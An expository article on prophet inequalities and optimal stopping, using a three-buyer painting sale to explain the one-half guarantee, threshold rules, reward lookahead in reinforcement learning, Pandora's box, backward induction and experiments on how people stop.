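# Prophet inequalities: choosing from values revealed one at a time

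## The setting: values revealed one at a time, and three ways of choosing

In probability theory, a prophet inequality is a guarantee for someone who must choose among uncertain rewards that arrive one at a time. The chooser knows beforehand how likely each reward is to be large or small, sees each one as it arrives, and must then take it or give it up for good. The prophet is an imaginary rival who knows every reward in advance and takes the largest. The inequality guarantees that the chooser's average reward is at least a certain fraction of the prophet's. In the classic result, that fraction is one half.

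People face this problem whenever they must accept or reject a job offer, a bid for a used car or an apartment to rent before they know what else is coming. It belongs to optimal stopping, the branch of probability that studies when to stop watching a random process and act. According to American Scientist's *Knowing When to Stop* (2009), one of the field's first discoveries came in 1875, when the English mathematician Arthur Cayley found the best stopping strategy for a buyer of lottery tickets.

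### The game

A chooser sees n non-negative rewards, called values, one at a time and may take only one. X1, ..., Xn stand for the values in order of arrival. Taking a value ends the game with that reward, and a refused value never comes back. Correa, Dütting and colleagues (2025) set up the game this way in their draft textbook, *Prophet Inequalities*. They assume that the chooser knows in advance the order of arrival and the probability distribution of each value, which lists the amounts that might appear and the probability of each. The chooser learns the actual amount only when the value arrives.

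Most of what follows uses one small example. The owner of a painting expects three buyers, one after another, and must answer each before meeting the next. Amounts are in thousands.

| Offer | Possible amounts | Expectation |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | 6 or 10, with equal chance | 8 |
| X2 | 12 or 0, with equal chance | 6 |
| X3 | 20 with probability 1/5, otherwise 0 | 4 |

The last column gives the expectation, or mean, of each offer. This is the sum of each possible amount times its probability. For the third offer, it is 20 × 1/5 + 0 × 4/5 = 4. No buyer will ever offer 4, but the third offer would average about 4 over a great many repetitions. The expectation is usually written E[...], and every reward in the theory is an expectation.

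The values must also be independent, which means that learning one doesn't change the odds on the others. When the first buyer offers 10, the second is still as likely to offer 12 as to offer nothing. Probabilities of independent events can be multiplied, so the chance that neither the second nor the third buyer offers anything is 1/2 × 4/5 = 2/5. Real buyers can violate this assumption. For example, all three may have read the same unfavourable report on the painting's authenticity, so a low first offer makes low offers from the other two more likely. The classic guarantee of one half requires independence, so a seller should check whether the offers have a common cause before relying on the guarantee.

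### Blind chooser, gambler, prophet

Three people could play this game with the same knowledge of the odds and differ only in how much they see before they act.

The blind chooser must take or refuse each value before seeing it. Because the values are independent, one value gives no information about later ones, so the blind chooser's best strategy is to pick the step with the largest mean. In the painting example, the first buyer's offer has the largest mean, so the owner accepts it unseen, for an expected 8.

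The gambler sees each value before deciding whether to take it, but knows only the odds for later values. For example, an owner can refuse an offer of 6 and wait, or accept an offer of 10 and send the other two buyers away.

The prophet sees all the amounts in advance and takes the largest, so the prophet's expected reward is E[max Xi]. With the painting, the third buyer offers 20 with probability 1/5, and the prophet takes it, since no other offer can be that high. This contributes 20 × 1/5 = 4. In the remaining 4/5 of cases, the third buyer offers nothing. The prophet then takes 12 if the second buyer offers it, and otherwise takes the first offer, which averages 8. These two possibilities are equally likely, so they average 10 and contribute 4/5 × 10 = 8. The prophet's expected reward is therefore 4 + 8 = 12.

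This number, the mean of the largest offer, is 12, whereas the largest mean in the table's last column is 8. The prophet gains the extra 4 by picking different buyers on different occasions. The gambler can capture some of this gain, but usually not all.

Much of the literature compares the gambler only with the prophet, not with the blind chooser. Merlis, Baudry and Perchet (2024) include all three in *The Value of Reward Lookahead in Reinforcement Learning*. They study reinforcement learning, in which agents learn to act in a changing environment to collect rewards, and they classify agents by how many steps of reward they see before acting. An agent with no lookahead is the blind chooser, one with one-step lookahead is the gambler, and one with full lookahead is the prophet.

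All three differ from the chooser in the better-known secretary problem, who has no distributions to go on, learns only how each candidate ranks against those already seen, and usually aims to pick the best one.

### Threshold rules

The simplest stopping rule is a threshold rule, in which the gambler sets a level in advance and takes the first value that reaches it. Suppose the owner of the painting sets a threshold of 12. The first buyer never offers that much. The second offers 12 with probability 1/2, which contributes 12 × 1/2 = 6 to the expected reward. If the second buyer offers nothing, the third offers 20 with probability 1/5, which adds 20 × 1/10 = 2. This threshold is too high for these buyers, since the owner's expected reward is 8, no better than the blind chooser's, and the painting remains unsold with probability 2/5.

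The level may also change from step to step. Correa and colleagues give an example with two values, each equally likely to be 1 or 2. The best plan is to take the first value if it is 2 and otherwise take the second, which amounts to a level of 2 followed by a level of 1. This plan earns 1.75 on average, the same as the prophet, because it gets a 2 whenever there is one. A gambler who must keep one level throughout earns only 1.5 on average, because a level of 2 sometimes leaves the gambler with nothing and a level of 1 means always taking the first value.

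Such figures depend on how the rule handles ties and the last value. Correa and colleagues allow a gambler to toss a coin when a value equals the level, and in their example a fair coin at a level of 1 raises 1.5 to 25/16, or about 1.56. In *Comparison of Threshold Stop Rules and Maximum for Independent Nonnegative Random Variables*, Samuel-Cahn (1984) has the gambler take the final value if no earlier one reached the level. This can do no harm because values are never negative, and in the two-value example it raises the result for a single level of 2 from 1.5 to 1.75. For a seller, the choice is whether to hold firm with the last buyer or accept whatever that buyer will pay.

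### The competitive ratio and the classic theorem

In the painting example, the owner who holds out for 12 earns 8 where the prophet earns 12, a ratio of 2/3. This figure describes one rule on one instance, an instance being a particular list of distributions in a particular order. Other buyers would give another figure. The competitive ratio of a rule is the fraction of the prophet's expected reward that the rule secures on every instance, however many values there are and whatever their distributions. In symbols, a method of choosing has competitive ratio α if

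E[gambler's reward] ≥ α · E[max Xi]

on all instances, and α is the largest number for which this holds. It always lies between 0 and 1. Many papers write the inverse, so that a "factor of 2" or "2-approximation" in the literature is a competitive ratio of 1/2.

The definition takes the worst case over the distributions of the offers, but for any given distributions it compares the average amounts the gambler and the prophet get. The ratio therefore may not hold in a single sale. An owner who accepts the first of three offers gets 30 percent of what the prophet gets if the offers are 6, 0 and 20, and the same amount as the prophet if they are 10, 0 and 0.

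By the classic theorem, if the values are independent and non-negative, the gambler always has a stopping rule that earns, in expectation, at least half of E[max Xi], and one half is the largest fraction that can be guaranteed for all instances. Instances with two values are enough to show that no larger fraction works. The first value is certain, and the second is a long shot, meaning that it is very large with very small probability and otherwise zero. The third offer for the painting is a mild version of a long shot.

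The first part assumes remarkably little. The guarantee of one half is the same for three buyers as for three thousand, whatever the shape of the distributions, although the prophet's advantage might seem to grow with every extra value to foresee. Correa and colleagues also point out that a single threshold, the same at every step, is enough to secure the half, even though such a rule is generally not the best one for a given instance.

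The floor may be easy to beat in a particular instance. The painting's owner can count on half of 12, or 6, but accepting the first offer unseen already yields 8. The theorem is not meant to predict what a good rule will earn. Someone who knows all three distributions can calculate the best rule and its expected reward exactly. For a chooser who has not done that calculation, or cannot, the theorem limits how much foresight could be worth. The expected reward with perfect foresight is at most twice that of the best stopping rule.

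### Origins

The result comes from Ulrich Krengel and Louis Sucheston's work on broad families of random processes, of which a list of independent values is a special case. They published this work in a three-page paper, *Semiamarts and finite values* (1977), and a long article the following year. According to Correa and colleagues, the two showed only that the right constant lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and they credited D. J. H. Garling with the proof that it is exactly 1/2. Authors who attribute the theorem to all three are following that acknowledgement.

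The foundational papers did not use the story of the gambler and the prophet. Correa and colleagues, relying on a 1997 German textbook, trace the word "prophet" to a short 1977 notice, "How to Bet Against a Prophet", also by Krengel and Sucheston. In *Prophet Compared to Gambler*, Krengel and Sucheston (1987) define the prophet as "a player with complete foresight" and the gambler as one who knows the past and the present. They analyze a different game, in which both players bet on the changes between successive values. Under the paper's conditions, the gambler can expect at least a third of the prophet's gain.

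Samuel-Cahn's 1984 paper simplified the subject considerably. She took a median of the largest value, a level it is equally likely to exceed or fall short of, and considered two rules: stop at the first value that is at least the median, or at the first value strictly above it. On every instance, at least one of these rules earns at least half of the prophet's reward. The gambler therefore needs only one number, which does not depend on the order in which the values come. Theodore Hill, Robert Kertz and Douglas Kennedy, among others, also developed the theory in those years, and Hill and Kertz (1992) reviewed the work published up to then and listed the open problems.

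Computer scientists took up the subject when Hajiaghayi, Kleinberg and Sandholm (2007), in *Automated Online Mechanism Design and Prophet Inequalities*, studied online sales, such as ticket sales, where buyers come and go and the seller cannot gather them all for an auction. Earlier work on such auctions had mostly assumed that the seller knows how many bidders to expect but not what they will bid. Hajiaghayi and colleagues argued that the reverse is often closer to the truth, since a seller with a record of past transactions has a fair idea of the distribution of bids. That knowledge puts the seller in the gambler's position, and the threshold becomes a posted price, which the seller sets without asking for bids and each buyer can take or leave.

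Correa and colleagues give a further reason for the rapid growth that followed. Computer scientists had long studied online algorithms, which must act before they have all their input, and had usually judged them against the worst possible input. The prophet setting offered a less pessimistic test. On the economic side, *Recent Developments in Prophet Inequalities* (Correa, Foncea and colleagues, 2018) singles out a 2010 paper by Chawla and others, which implicitly showed that a seller can find revenue-maximizing posted prices by solving a stopping problem. José Correa, Patricio Foncea and others later proved the converse, so any method for one problem now also works for the other.

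## What it is worth to see a value before deciding on it

The owner of the painting gets 8 on average by accepting the first offer unseen. An owner who hears each offer before answering can get 9 on average by accepting 10 from the first buyer but refusing 6, then accepting 12 from the second buyer or, failing that, whatever the third will pay. The first buyer offers 10 half the time, which contributes 5. Otherwise the owner goes on to the other two buyers, who bring in 1/2 × 12 + 1/2 × 4 = 8 on average, which contributes 4. Hearing the offers is therefore worth 1 here. In other instances it multiplies the reward many times over, by a factor of at most the number of values.

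### Between the largest mean and n times the largest mean

Neither coin tosses nor reactions to values already refused can improve on the blind chooser's best plan, which is to pick the step with the largest mean. Since the values are independent, a value taken unseen brings in its mean on average whatever came before it, so the expected reward of any plan is

P(take X1) · E[X1] + ... + P(take Xn) · E[Xn].

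The probabilities add up to at most 1, so this sum can't exceed the largest mean. For example, an owner who tosses a coin between the first two buyers gets 7 instead of 8.

The gambler has a ceiling too:

gambler ≤ prophet ≤ E[X1] + ... + E[Xn] ≤ n × largest mean.

The first inequality holds because the prophet could copy the gambler's choices. The second holds because the largest of several non-negative numbers is never more than their sum, and the third because no mean exceeds the largest one. For the painting, the chain is 9 ≤ 12 ≤ 18 ≤ 24. Assaf, Goldstein and Samuel-Cahn (2001), in *A Statistical Version of Prophet Inequalities*, point out that the prophet's upper bound of n times the largest mean holds even when the values depend on one another, and that no smaller multiple would always suffice.

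For the gambler to come close to that ceiling, the means must be nearly equal, and the largest value must nearly equal the sum, so that two values are rarely non-zero together. Long shots satisfy both conditions. Let each of n independent values be 1/ε with a small probability ε, and otherwise 0. Every mean is 1, so the blind chooser gets 1. A gambler who takes the first non-zero value gets 1/ε unless all n values are zero, which makes the expected reward

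(1 − (1 − ε)^n)/ε = 1 + (1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + ... + (1 − ε)^(n−1).

The sum on the right shows where the gain comes from. The gambler reaches a given step only if all the earlier values were zero, and each step reached adds its mean of 1 to the expected total. As ε shrinks, the probability of reaching every step tends to 1, so the total tends to n. The blind chooser must pick one step and forgo the other n − 1 means. The prophet earns the same as the gambler in this instance, because all the non-zero values are equal.

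With ten values, the gambler's expected reward is 6.51 when ε is 1/10, 9.56 when it is 1/100 and 9.96 when it is 1/1000. But at ε = 1/1000 the gambler gets nothing 99 percent of the time and 1000 the rest of the time, so someone who plays only once may not care much about the near-tenfold gain in expected reward.

### Spread, not the mean, sets the gain

Ordinary values give a much smaller gain. Suppose there are ten values, each uniform on [0, 1], meaning that every amount between 0 and 1 is equally likely. On average, the blind chooser gets 0.5, the gambler gets 0.861 with the best rule, and the prophet gets 0.909. The best rule is found by working backwards from the last value. The gambler gets 1.72 times as much as the blind chooser, and adding more values cannot raise this factor above 2, because no value exceeds 1.

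The next table scales the uniform values up to a mean of 1, so every row has the same ten means and the blind chooser always gets 1.

| Each of ten values | Gambler | Prophet |
|---|---|---|
| always 1 | 1 | 1 |
| uniform between 0 and 2 | 1.72 | 1.82 |
| 10 with probability 1/10, otherwise 0 | 6.51 | 6.51 |
| 100 with probability 1/100, otherwise 0 | 9.56 | 9.56 |

When the first buyer makes an offer, the owner can fall back on the later buyers, who are worth 8 on average. An owner who sees the offer before deciding gets the larger of the offer and 8, while an owner who doesn't see it gets the larger of the *average* offer and 8. If the offer is equally likely to be 6 or 10, the first owner averages 9 and the second 8. If it is 0 or 16 instead, the mean is still 8, but the owner who looks averages 1/2 × 16 + 1/2 × 8 = 12. If it is 9 or 15, the mean rises to 12 but looking is worth nothing,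 since the owner would accept either amount. Looking helps only when the offer can fall on either side of the fallback, and it helps more the further the offer can rise above or drop below it.

E[max(X, Y)] is never less than max(E[X], E[Y]). In *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Transition Predictions*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use this inequality to explain the value of a forecast. Information that arrives before a choice moves the maximum inside the expectation, and in a problem with many steps the gain recurs at every step. They call this the Bellman–Jensen effect.

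### Agents that see rewards before they act

The same comparison extends to choosers who do more than decide when to stop. A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly in a changing environment. At each of H steps, the environment is in some state and the agent picks one of A actions. The state and action determine the probability distributions of the reward and the next state. The agent tries to maximize its expected total reward. Merlis and colleagues compare an agent without lookahead, which corresponds to the blind chooser, with one that sees the rewards of the next L steps, as a driver might see the traffic at the next few junctions.

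Their competitive ratio has the blind agent in the numerator. They fix the environment and the mean of every reward, consider all non-negative reward distributions with those means, and take the smallest value of

(best expected total without lookahead) / (best expected total with L steps of lookahead).

Fixing the means also fixes the numerator, because an agent that can't see rewards in advance can respond only to their means. The worst case is therefore the distribution that helps the lookahead agent most. Merlis and colleagues prove that this distribution is long shots for every L. For an agent that sees everything in advance, the argument parallels the chain of inequalities above. The agent can earn no more than the sum, over every step, state and action, of the mean reward times the best possible chance of getting there. As rewards become rarer, a run almost never has more than one,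 and the agent can head straight for it, so its expected earnings get arbitrarily close to that sum.

With one step of lookahead, the worst ratio over all environments is of order 1/(AH), however many states there are. The agent gains a factor of up to A by choosing among its actions, and a factor of up to H by waiting for a step with a reward available. If its actions don't affect the next state, waiting doesn't help, so the worst ratio is 1/A. Seeing further ahead doesn't help either.

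A stopping problem is a chain of states in which one action moves on to the next state and every other action takes a reward and ends the game. Merlis and colleagues find that the worst ratio for such a chain is the largest mean divided by the sum of the means, which is at least 1/((A − 1)H). With a single reward per state, A is 2 and the bound becomes 1/n, which agrees with the long shots above. They also observe that most of the benefit in a chain comes from the first step of lookahead, since an agent with only that step is guaranteed half of what full foresight earns. This guarantee depends on how the agent can move between states. In a chain, the agent can reach a later reward only by going forward, so knowing where it lies helps little. On a square grid, where the agent moves up or right at each step, there are reward distributions for which one step of lookahead earns only a fraction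 of order 1/H of what full foresight earns. The gambler's guarantee of half therefore does not extend from stopping problems to sequential decisions in general.

Merlis (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Lookahead Information*, gives an example with only two states. In the first state, one action stays put and pays nothing. Each of the other A − 1 actions pays 1 with probability 1/m, where m = (A − 1)H, and moves to a second state where there is nothing more to earn. An agent that can't see the rewards gets one try and earns 1/m. An agent that can see them stays put until some action would pay, so it has m chances in all, and earns

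1 − (1 − 1/m)^m,

which is always above 0.63. With three actions and ten steps, m is 20, and the two agents earn 0.05 and 0.64, a factor of nearly 13. This is the long-shot game again, with m values instead of n. Making the rewards rarer brings the factor closer to m itself. If each action pays with probability 1/1000, for instance, it is 19.8.

### Agents that see where an action leads

Seeing the next state can be worth far more than seeing the next reward. In another of Merlis's examples, the agent has to cross a chain of H/2 states to reach a reward at the far end. At every state, one action keeps the agent in place, and each of the others moves it forward with probability 1/A and otherwise leads to a dead end. With ten actions, twenty steps and ten moves to make, an agent that can't see the outcomes has to guess right ten times in a row, so it succeeds once in ten billion attempts. An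 agent that sees where each action would lead can wait until one is safe. At least one is safe about 61 percent of the time, so the agent gets across in roughly nine attempts out of ten.

The difference arises because the gains from foresight about rewards add, while those from foresight about states multiply. Knowing rewards in advance gives the agent more chances to collect them. Knowing states in advance removes a risk at every move, and the agent must survive every move.

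Seeing further ahead can make the best plan harder to compute. Pla, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead*, study agents that see which states they would reach under every possible sequence of ℓ actions. For ℓ = 1, they find the best plan in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For ℓ of 2 or more, they prove that the task is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method for it would also solve many other problems for which nobody knows one. In their proof, the agent may wait at the start for as long as it likes, and two steps of foresight show it a random set of k options out of n. To decide which set is worth waiting for, it must find the k random variables with the largest expected maximum, a problem already known to be NP-hard. The expected maximum is also what a prophet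 choosing among those variables would receive on average.

That proof required an agent that discounts delayed rewards very little. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Transition Lookahead* (Pla, Richard and colleagues, 2026) removes this condition, showing that the problem is NP-hard for every fixed discount factor γ, the number below 1 by which each step of delay multiplies a reward. It also shows that if the depth ℓ is fixed, a plan very close to the best one can be found in polynomial time. The method draws a modest sample of possible futures and plans as if there were no others, but the computation it needs still grows exponentially with ℓ. In a simulation of a wind farm with a battery, with 2,100 states and noisy forecasts, the method cut costs by more than an earlier controller that acted on each forecast in whole blocks.

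The usual shortcut is to plan in blocks, where the agent gets a forecast for the next K steps and receives another only after those steps are over. Lu and colleagues let the agent react to the states it meets within a block, and planning then takes little computation. If the forecasts are exact and cover every action, and each reward is at most 1, the agent's loss relative to complete foresight is at most γ^K/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.9, the largest possible total discounted reward is 10, and the bound is about 3.5 for blocks of ten steps and 0.05 for blocks of fifty.

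Short blocks can nevertheless fail badly. In *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Lookahead Information Via Adaptive Batching*, Merlis (2026) gives an example in which a single forced move leads to a tree with A^ℓ final moves, each of which gives a reward of 1 with probability A^(−ℓ). An agent that looks ℓ steps ahead from the root of the tree finds a rewarded move more than half the time. An agent restricted to blocks of a preset length sees the rewards only when it is deep inside the tree, and earns at most A^(1−ℓ/2), which is 1/256 with four actions and ℓ = 10. This is consistent with the bound of Lu and colleagues, which allows the largest loss when the reward lies just beyond the end of the first forecast, as it does here. Merlis instead lets the length of each block depend on the current state, which keeps planning tractable and lets the agent look the full ℓ steps ahead from the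 root of the tree.

### Noisy signals

A chooser often sees only an indication of the value. Assaf and colleagues use the example of a firm that hires a typist. The firm cares about the typist's long-run performance Xi but observes only the score Zi on a short test, and must decide before the next candidate arrives. If the pairs (Xi, Zi) are independent of one another and the firm knows their distributions, it can replace each Xi with

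Wi = E[Xi given Zi],

the average performance of candidates with that test score. Stopping at candidate i brings in Wi on average, so the game is an ordinary one with the values W1, ..., Wn, and every guarantee for independent values carries over. The signal need not be a single number. A test score together with a reference letter works in the same way.

Suppose the owner of the painting must accept or refuse each buyer before hearing the offer, but a dealer predicts whether it will be the high or the low one and is right 90 percent of the time. The first buyer's offer is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6 on average after a prediction of "high" and 6.4 after a prediction of "low". For the second buyer, the averages are 10.8 and 1.2. An owner who refuses the first buyer accepts the second after a "high" and otherwise gets 4, for an average of 1/2 × 10.8 + 1/2 × 4 = 7.4. This is more than 6.4,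 so the owner does better to refuse the first buyer after a "low". With this strategy the owner averages 8.5, halfway between the blind chooser's 8 and the gambler's 9.

If the dealer is right only 75 percent of the time, the first offer is worth 9 or 7, depending on the prediction, and the remaining buyers are worth 6.5. The owner therefore accepts the first buyer whatever the dealer predicts and gets 8, the same as without a dealer. In this example, the predictions are worthless unless the dealer is right more than 80 percent of the time. Noise leaves the mean of each Wi unchanged but brings its possible amounts closer together, which makes looking less useful.

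The guarantee of one half now refers to a weaker prophet, who sees all the signals in advance but not the true values. With the 90 percent dealer, that prophet would average 10.56, compared with 12 for a prophet who knew the offers. Against a prophet who knows the true values, there may be almost no guarantee left. In an example from Assaf and colleagues, each of n values is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, and the chooser misreads each one with probability θ. At θ = 0 the chooser does as well as the prophet. At θ = 1/2 the readings are pure noise, so the chooser averages p, and the ratio of this to the prophet's average falls toward 1/n as p shrinks.

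### Paying to look

Seeing a value may also take money or time, such as a fee for an appraisal or a day spent on an interview. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved a version that economists call Pandora's box. There are n closed boxes, and box i holds an independent random prize vi that the searcher can see only by paying a fee ci. The searcher can stop at any time. Unlike the gambler, the searcher can also open the boxes in any order and keep the best prize found so far, even if it came from an earlier box.

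The best policy could in principle depend on everything found so far, but Weitzman proved that one number per box is enough. This number, the box's reservation price σi, is the solution of

ci = E[max(vi − σi, 0)].

The reservation price σi of box i is the sure prize that would make the searcher indifferent between keeping it and paying to open the box. The searcher opens boxes in decreasing order of σi and stops as soon as the best prize so far exceeds the reservation price of every closed box.

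*Pandora's Box and Index Policies* (Singla, 2022) illustrates the rule with two boxes that cost 1 each to open. The first holds 4 or 0 with equal chance, and the second always holds 2. Both have a mean of 2, so opening either box alone earns 1 on average. But the first has a reservation price of 2, because 1/2 × (4 − 2) = 1, and the second has a reservation price of 1, because 2 − 1 = 1. Opening the first box first earns 3 if it holds 4. Otherwise the searcher opens the second box and ends with 2 − 2 = 0, so the average is 3/2. Opening the second box first earns 1 on average, whether or not the searcher then opens the first.

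Singla's proof that the rule is optimal starts with an investor who offers to pay the fee for a box in return for any part of the prize above σi. The definition of σi makes this a fair deal, so the searcher can be treated as paying no fees and keeping only the capped prize min(vi, σi). No policy can then earn more than the expected largest capped prize. A policy falls short of this if it ends up with a box whose capped prize isn't the largest, or if it opens a box whose prize exceeds σi and doesn't take that prize. Pandora's rule never does either. The searcher opens boxes in decreasing order of reservation price, so a prize above its own box's reservation price also exceeds those of all the remaining boxes, and the search ends there.

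In the painting example, this order is the reverse of the order of the means. Suppose that the three buyers are willing to wait and that the owner can approach them in any order, at a cost of 1 each. The reservation prices for the first, second and third buyers are 8, 10 and 15, and their mean offers are 8, 6 and 4. The owner should therefore start with the third buyer, who has the lowest mean offer. Following the rule, the owner averages 9.8 after fees.

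Weitzman's own example is similar. A research department can develop one technology that will save 55 or 100 with equal chance, at a cost of 15, or another that will save 240 with probability 1/5 and otherwise nothing, at a cost of 20. The first has the higher mean, the lower cost and the smaller risk, yet the department should start with the second. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) leaves out the delays that Weitzman included and finds reservation prices of 70 and 140. Starting with the riskier project then earns 78 on average, against 75 for the best plan that starts with the safer one. If the riskier project succeeds, the department can avoid the cost of the safer one, but the riskier project is worth trying even after the safer one has saved 100. Weitzman notes that amounts below a box's reservation price don't affect its place in the order, because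 the only reason to open a box now instead of later is the chance that it will end the search. *The Gittins Index* (2025) uses Pandora's box to introduce a much wider family of problems in which the best policy is determined by a similar index, calculated separately for each option.

This simplicity depends on having to open a box before taking it. If the owner may also accept a buyer unseen, it is better to approach the third and second buyers as before and, if neither offers anything, to accept the first without paying to hear the offer. This raises the average from 9.8 to 10.2. Beyhaghi and Cai report that finding the best policy with this extra option is NP-hard in general, although efficient methods can come as close to it as one likes. A searcher can always get at least 80 percent of the best possible average by choosing in advance one box that may be taken unseen and opening any other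 box before taking it. If the searcher pays fees and can't go back to earlier prizes, the problem is the gambler's with costs added. They also report that a simple threshold rule then earns at least half of the optimum, by a reduction to the prophet inequality.

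## Computing the best stopping rule step by step

The painting's owner averages 9 by refusing 6 from the first buyer and accepting 10, and no other plan earns more. Backward induction, also known as dynamic programming, finds this plan with a short calculation that starts from the last buyer and works back to the first. The same method finds the best rule for any list of independent values.

To judge an offer, the gambler has to know what refusing it is worth, which depends on how well the gambler will choose later. Only the last step has no later choices, so the calculation begins there. Let Gi be the worth of step i, meaning the best expected reward of a gambler who has refused everything before step i and has not yet seen Xi. Then

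Gn = E[Xn],

Gi = E[max(Xi, Gi+1)] for i = n − 1, n − 2, ..., 1.

The gambler takes Xi if it exceeds Gi+1, the worth of continuing, and refuses it if it is smaller. If they are equal, either choice is equally good. The gambler always takes the last value. For the painting, G3 = 4, G2 = 1/2 × 12 + 1/2 × 4 = 8 and G1 = 1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × 8 = 9, so the owner's threshold is 8 for the first buyer and 4 for the second. The owner refuses 6 from the first buyer, although neither later buyer offers more than 6 on average, because continuing is worth 8 when the owner can hear the second offer before deciding whether to wait for the third.

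Kesselheim (2020), in *Optimal Stopping*, gives an example where this effect is stronger. The first value is 0, 1, 2 or 10, the second is 0 or 3, the third is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the fourth is 1 or 2. Each value's possible outcomes are equally likely. The thresholds for the first three steps are 2.5, 2 and 1.5, so the gambler should refuse a first value of 2, even though each later value has a mean of only 1.5. The best rule earns 4.375 on average, and the prophet gets only slightly more, about 4.41.

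### Why no other rule does better

A stopping rule could also use coin tosses or the values refused so far. To prove that neither helps, it is enough to show that from any step i onwards, no rule has an expected reward above Gi. Correa and colleagues and Kesselheim both prove this by induction from the last step.

At the last step, any rule collects at most Xn, which averages Gn. Now suppose the claim holds from step i + 1 onwards, and consider a gambler who sees the amount x at step i. Taking it brings in x, and refusing it brings in at most Gi+1 on average, by assumption. The expected reward is therefore at most the larger of x and Gi+1, even if the gambler chooses between the two options at random. Averaged over the possible amounts x, this limit is E[max(Xi, Gi+1)], which is Gi. The threshold rule reaches the limit at every step, so it is optimal.

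The proof uses independence when it treats Gi+1 as a single number. If the values were dependent, the expected reward from continuing would depend on what the gambler had already seen, and one fixed threshold per step would no longer be enough. With independent values, the gambler can forget every refused value, and the plan consists of n − 1 thresholds.

The thresholds never rise from one step to the next. Kesselheim explains that a gambler at step i could ignore Xi and play from step i + 1, so Gi is at least Gi+1. A gambler may therefore refuse an amount and later accept a smaller one, but only if the threshold has fallen because less can be expected from the remaining values.

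### Ten uniform values

Take again the ten values that are each uniform on [0, 1]. All the distributions are the same, so the worth of continuing depends only on how many values are left. Let v(k) be the worth of k values. One value is worth its mean, so v(1) = 0.5. With k + 1 values left, the gambler refuses the next one with probability v(k) and then expects v(k). Otherwise the gambler takes it, and it averages (1 + v(k))/2. Hence

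v(k+1) = v(k) × v(k) + (1 − v(k)) × (1 + v(k))/2 = (1 + v(k)²)/2.

*The Duration of Optimal Stopping Problems* (Demers, 2018) credits this recursion to a 1956 paper by Moser. Starting from 0.5, it gives 0.625, 0.695, 0.742 and so on, up to v(9) = 0.850 and v(10) = 0.861. The gambler's expected reward is v(10), and the threshold for the first value is v(9) because nine values remain after it.

| Step | Threshold | Chance of reaching this step | Chance of taking the value once there |
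|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 | 100% | 15% |
| 2 | 0.836 | 85% | 16% |
| 3 | 0.820 | 71% | 18% |
| 4 | 0.800 | 58% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.775 | 47% | 22% |
| 6 | 0.742 | 36% | 26% |
| 7 | 0.695 | 27% | 30% |
| 8 | 0.625 | 19% | 38% |
| 9 | 0.500 | 12% | 50% |
| 10 | 0 | 6% | 100% |

The thresholds fall slowly at first and quickly at the end because an extra value adds

v(k+1) − v(k) = (1 − v(k))²/2

to the gambler's prospects. A gambler who already expects 0.85 gains little from one more draw, since few draws will beat that. A gambler who expects only 0.5 gains 0.125. The loss of a chance therefore hardly matters early on and matters a great deal near the end.

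On average, this gambler looks at 4.6 of the ten values. According to Demers, the share of values the gambler looks at approaches one third as the sequence gets longer. For long sequences, Demers quotes an approximation to the threshold with m values left, 1 − 2/(m + ln m + 1.768), which lets the gambler skip the recursion. For m = 9 it gives 0.846, while the recursion gives 0.850. For the first of a hundred values it gives 0.981.

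A small mistake in one threshold reduces the expected reward only slightly. If the expected reward from continuing is v and the gambler uses a threshold of t instead of v, the expected reward falls by (t − v)²/2. For example, using 0.6 instead of 0.5 lowers it by 0.005.

### How people stop when they know the odds

Few people who buy a plane ticket or sell a car run this calculation. Psychologists have compared people's choices with its results by teaching participants the distribution and then letting them play many rounds.

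Baumann, Singmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Linear Threshold Model for Optimal Stopping Behavior*, asked 129 people to buy a plane ticket within ten days. Prices varied randomly each day around a mean of $180, with a standard deviation of $20. Participants first saw 50 sample prices and practised drawing the distribution. Each then played 200 rounds, seeing one price at a time. They could not go back to a price they had refused, and they had to buy on the tenth day if they had not already done so. They earned 20 points for buying the cheapest of the ten tickets, none for the most expensive, and a proportionate number for those in between. Since the participants were buying, the best thresholds rise towards the end instead of falling.

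Participants averaged 17.1 points, 6 percent less than the optimal rule would have earned. They stopped after 4.7 prices on average, compared with 5.2 for the optimal rule. In the early days they accepted prices they should have refused, and from about the seventh day they refused prices they should have accepted. On the ninth day the best rule is to buy at any price below the mean, which occurs half the time, but participants bought only 28 percent of the time. Their thresholds lay almost exactly on a straight line, whereas the optimal ones follow a curve. Their scores didn't improve over the 200 rounds.

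In a second experiment, Baumann and colleagues changed the distribution of ticket prices. People searched too long when cheap tickets were rare, which was also where they lost the most, and stopped too soon when cheap tickets were plentiful. A simulated buyer using the best price thresholds that lie on a straight line made the same mistakes. The third experiment used realistic prices for 60 ordinary products, and participants saw only each product's average price beforehand. They again stopped too early in some cases and too late in others.

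In *Subjective optimality in finite sequential decision-making*, Sin, Seon and colleagues (2021) ran a test closer to the uniform example. They told 64 people that every whole number from 0 to 150 was equally likely, and paid them according to the sum of the numbers they accepted over 200 rounds. Some had two chances per round, others five or ten. At the next-to-last chance, everyone should accept anything above 75, the mean of the final number, however many chances have gone by. The average thresholds at that point were 79, 90 and 94 for the groups with two, five and ten chances. Sin and colleagues suggest that people compare a number with the result they were hoping for, which is higher in a longer round.

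Sin and colleagues also dispute that people's thresholds fall in a straight line. In a separate experiment with five chances, in which participants didn't know the maximum, the average threshold fell by 4.7, then 5.4, then 15.4 between successive chances. The optimal thresholds fall by about 7.0, 10.5 and 18.8. People's thresholds were too high and fell too slowly, but the drops did grow larger, as the optimal ones do. The two models fitted individual choices about equally well, and Sin and colleagues allow that the studies' results may differ because one used normal distributions and the other uniform ones. When they made people wait about two seconds before answering each number, the early thresholds dropped below the optimal ones, so even a short delay can reverse the direction of the error.

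These mistakes lower the expected score less than their size suggests. By the squared formula above, using a threshold of 94 instead of 75 at the next-to-last chance loses only about 1 point from an expected 94. This helps explain how people can misplace nearly every threshold and still finish within a few percent of the best possible score.

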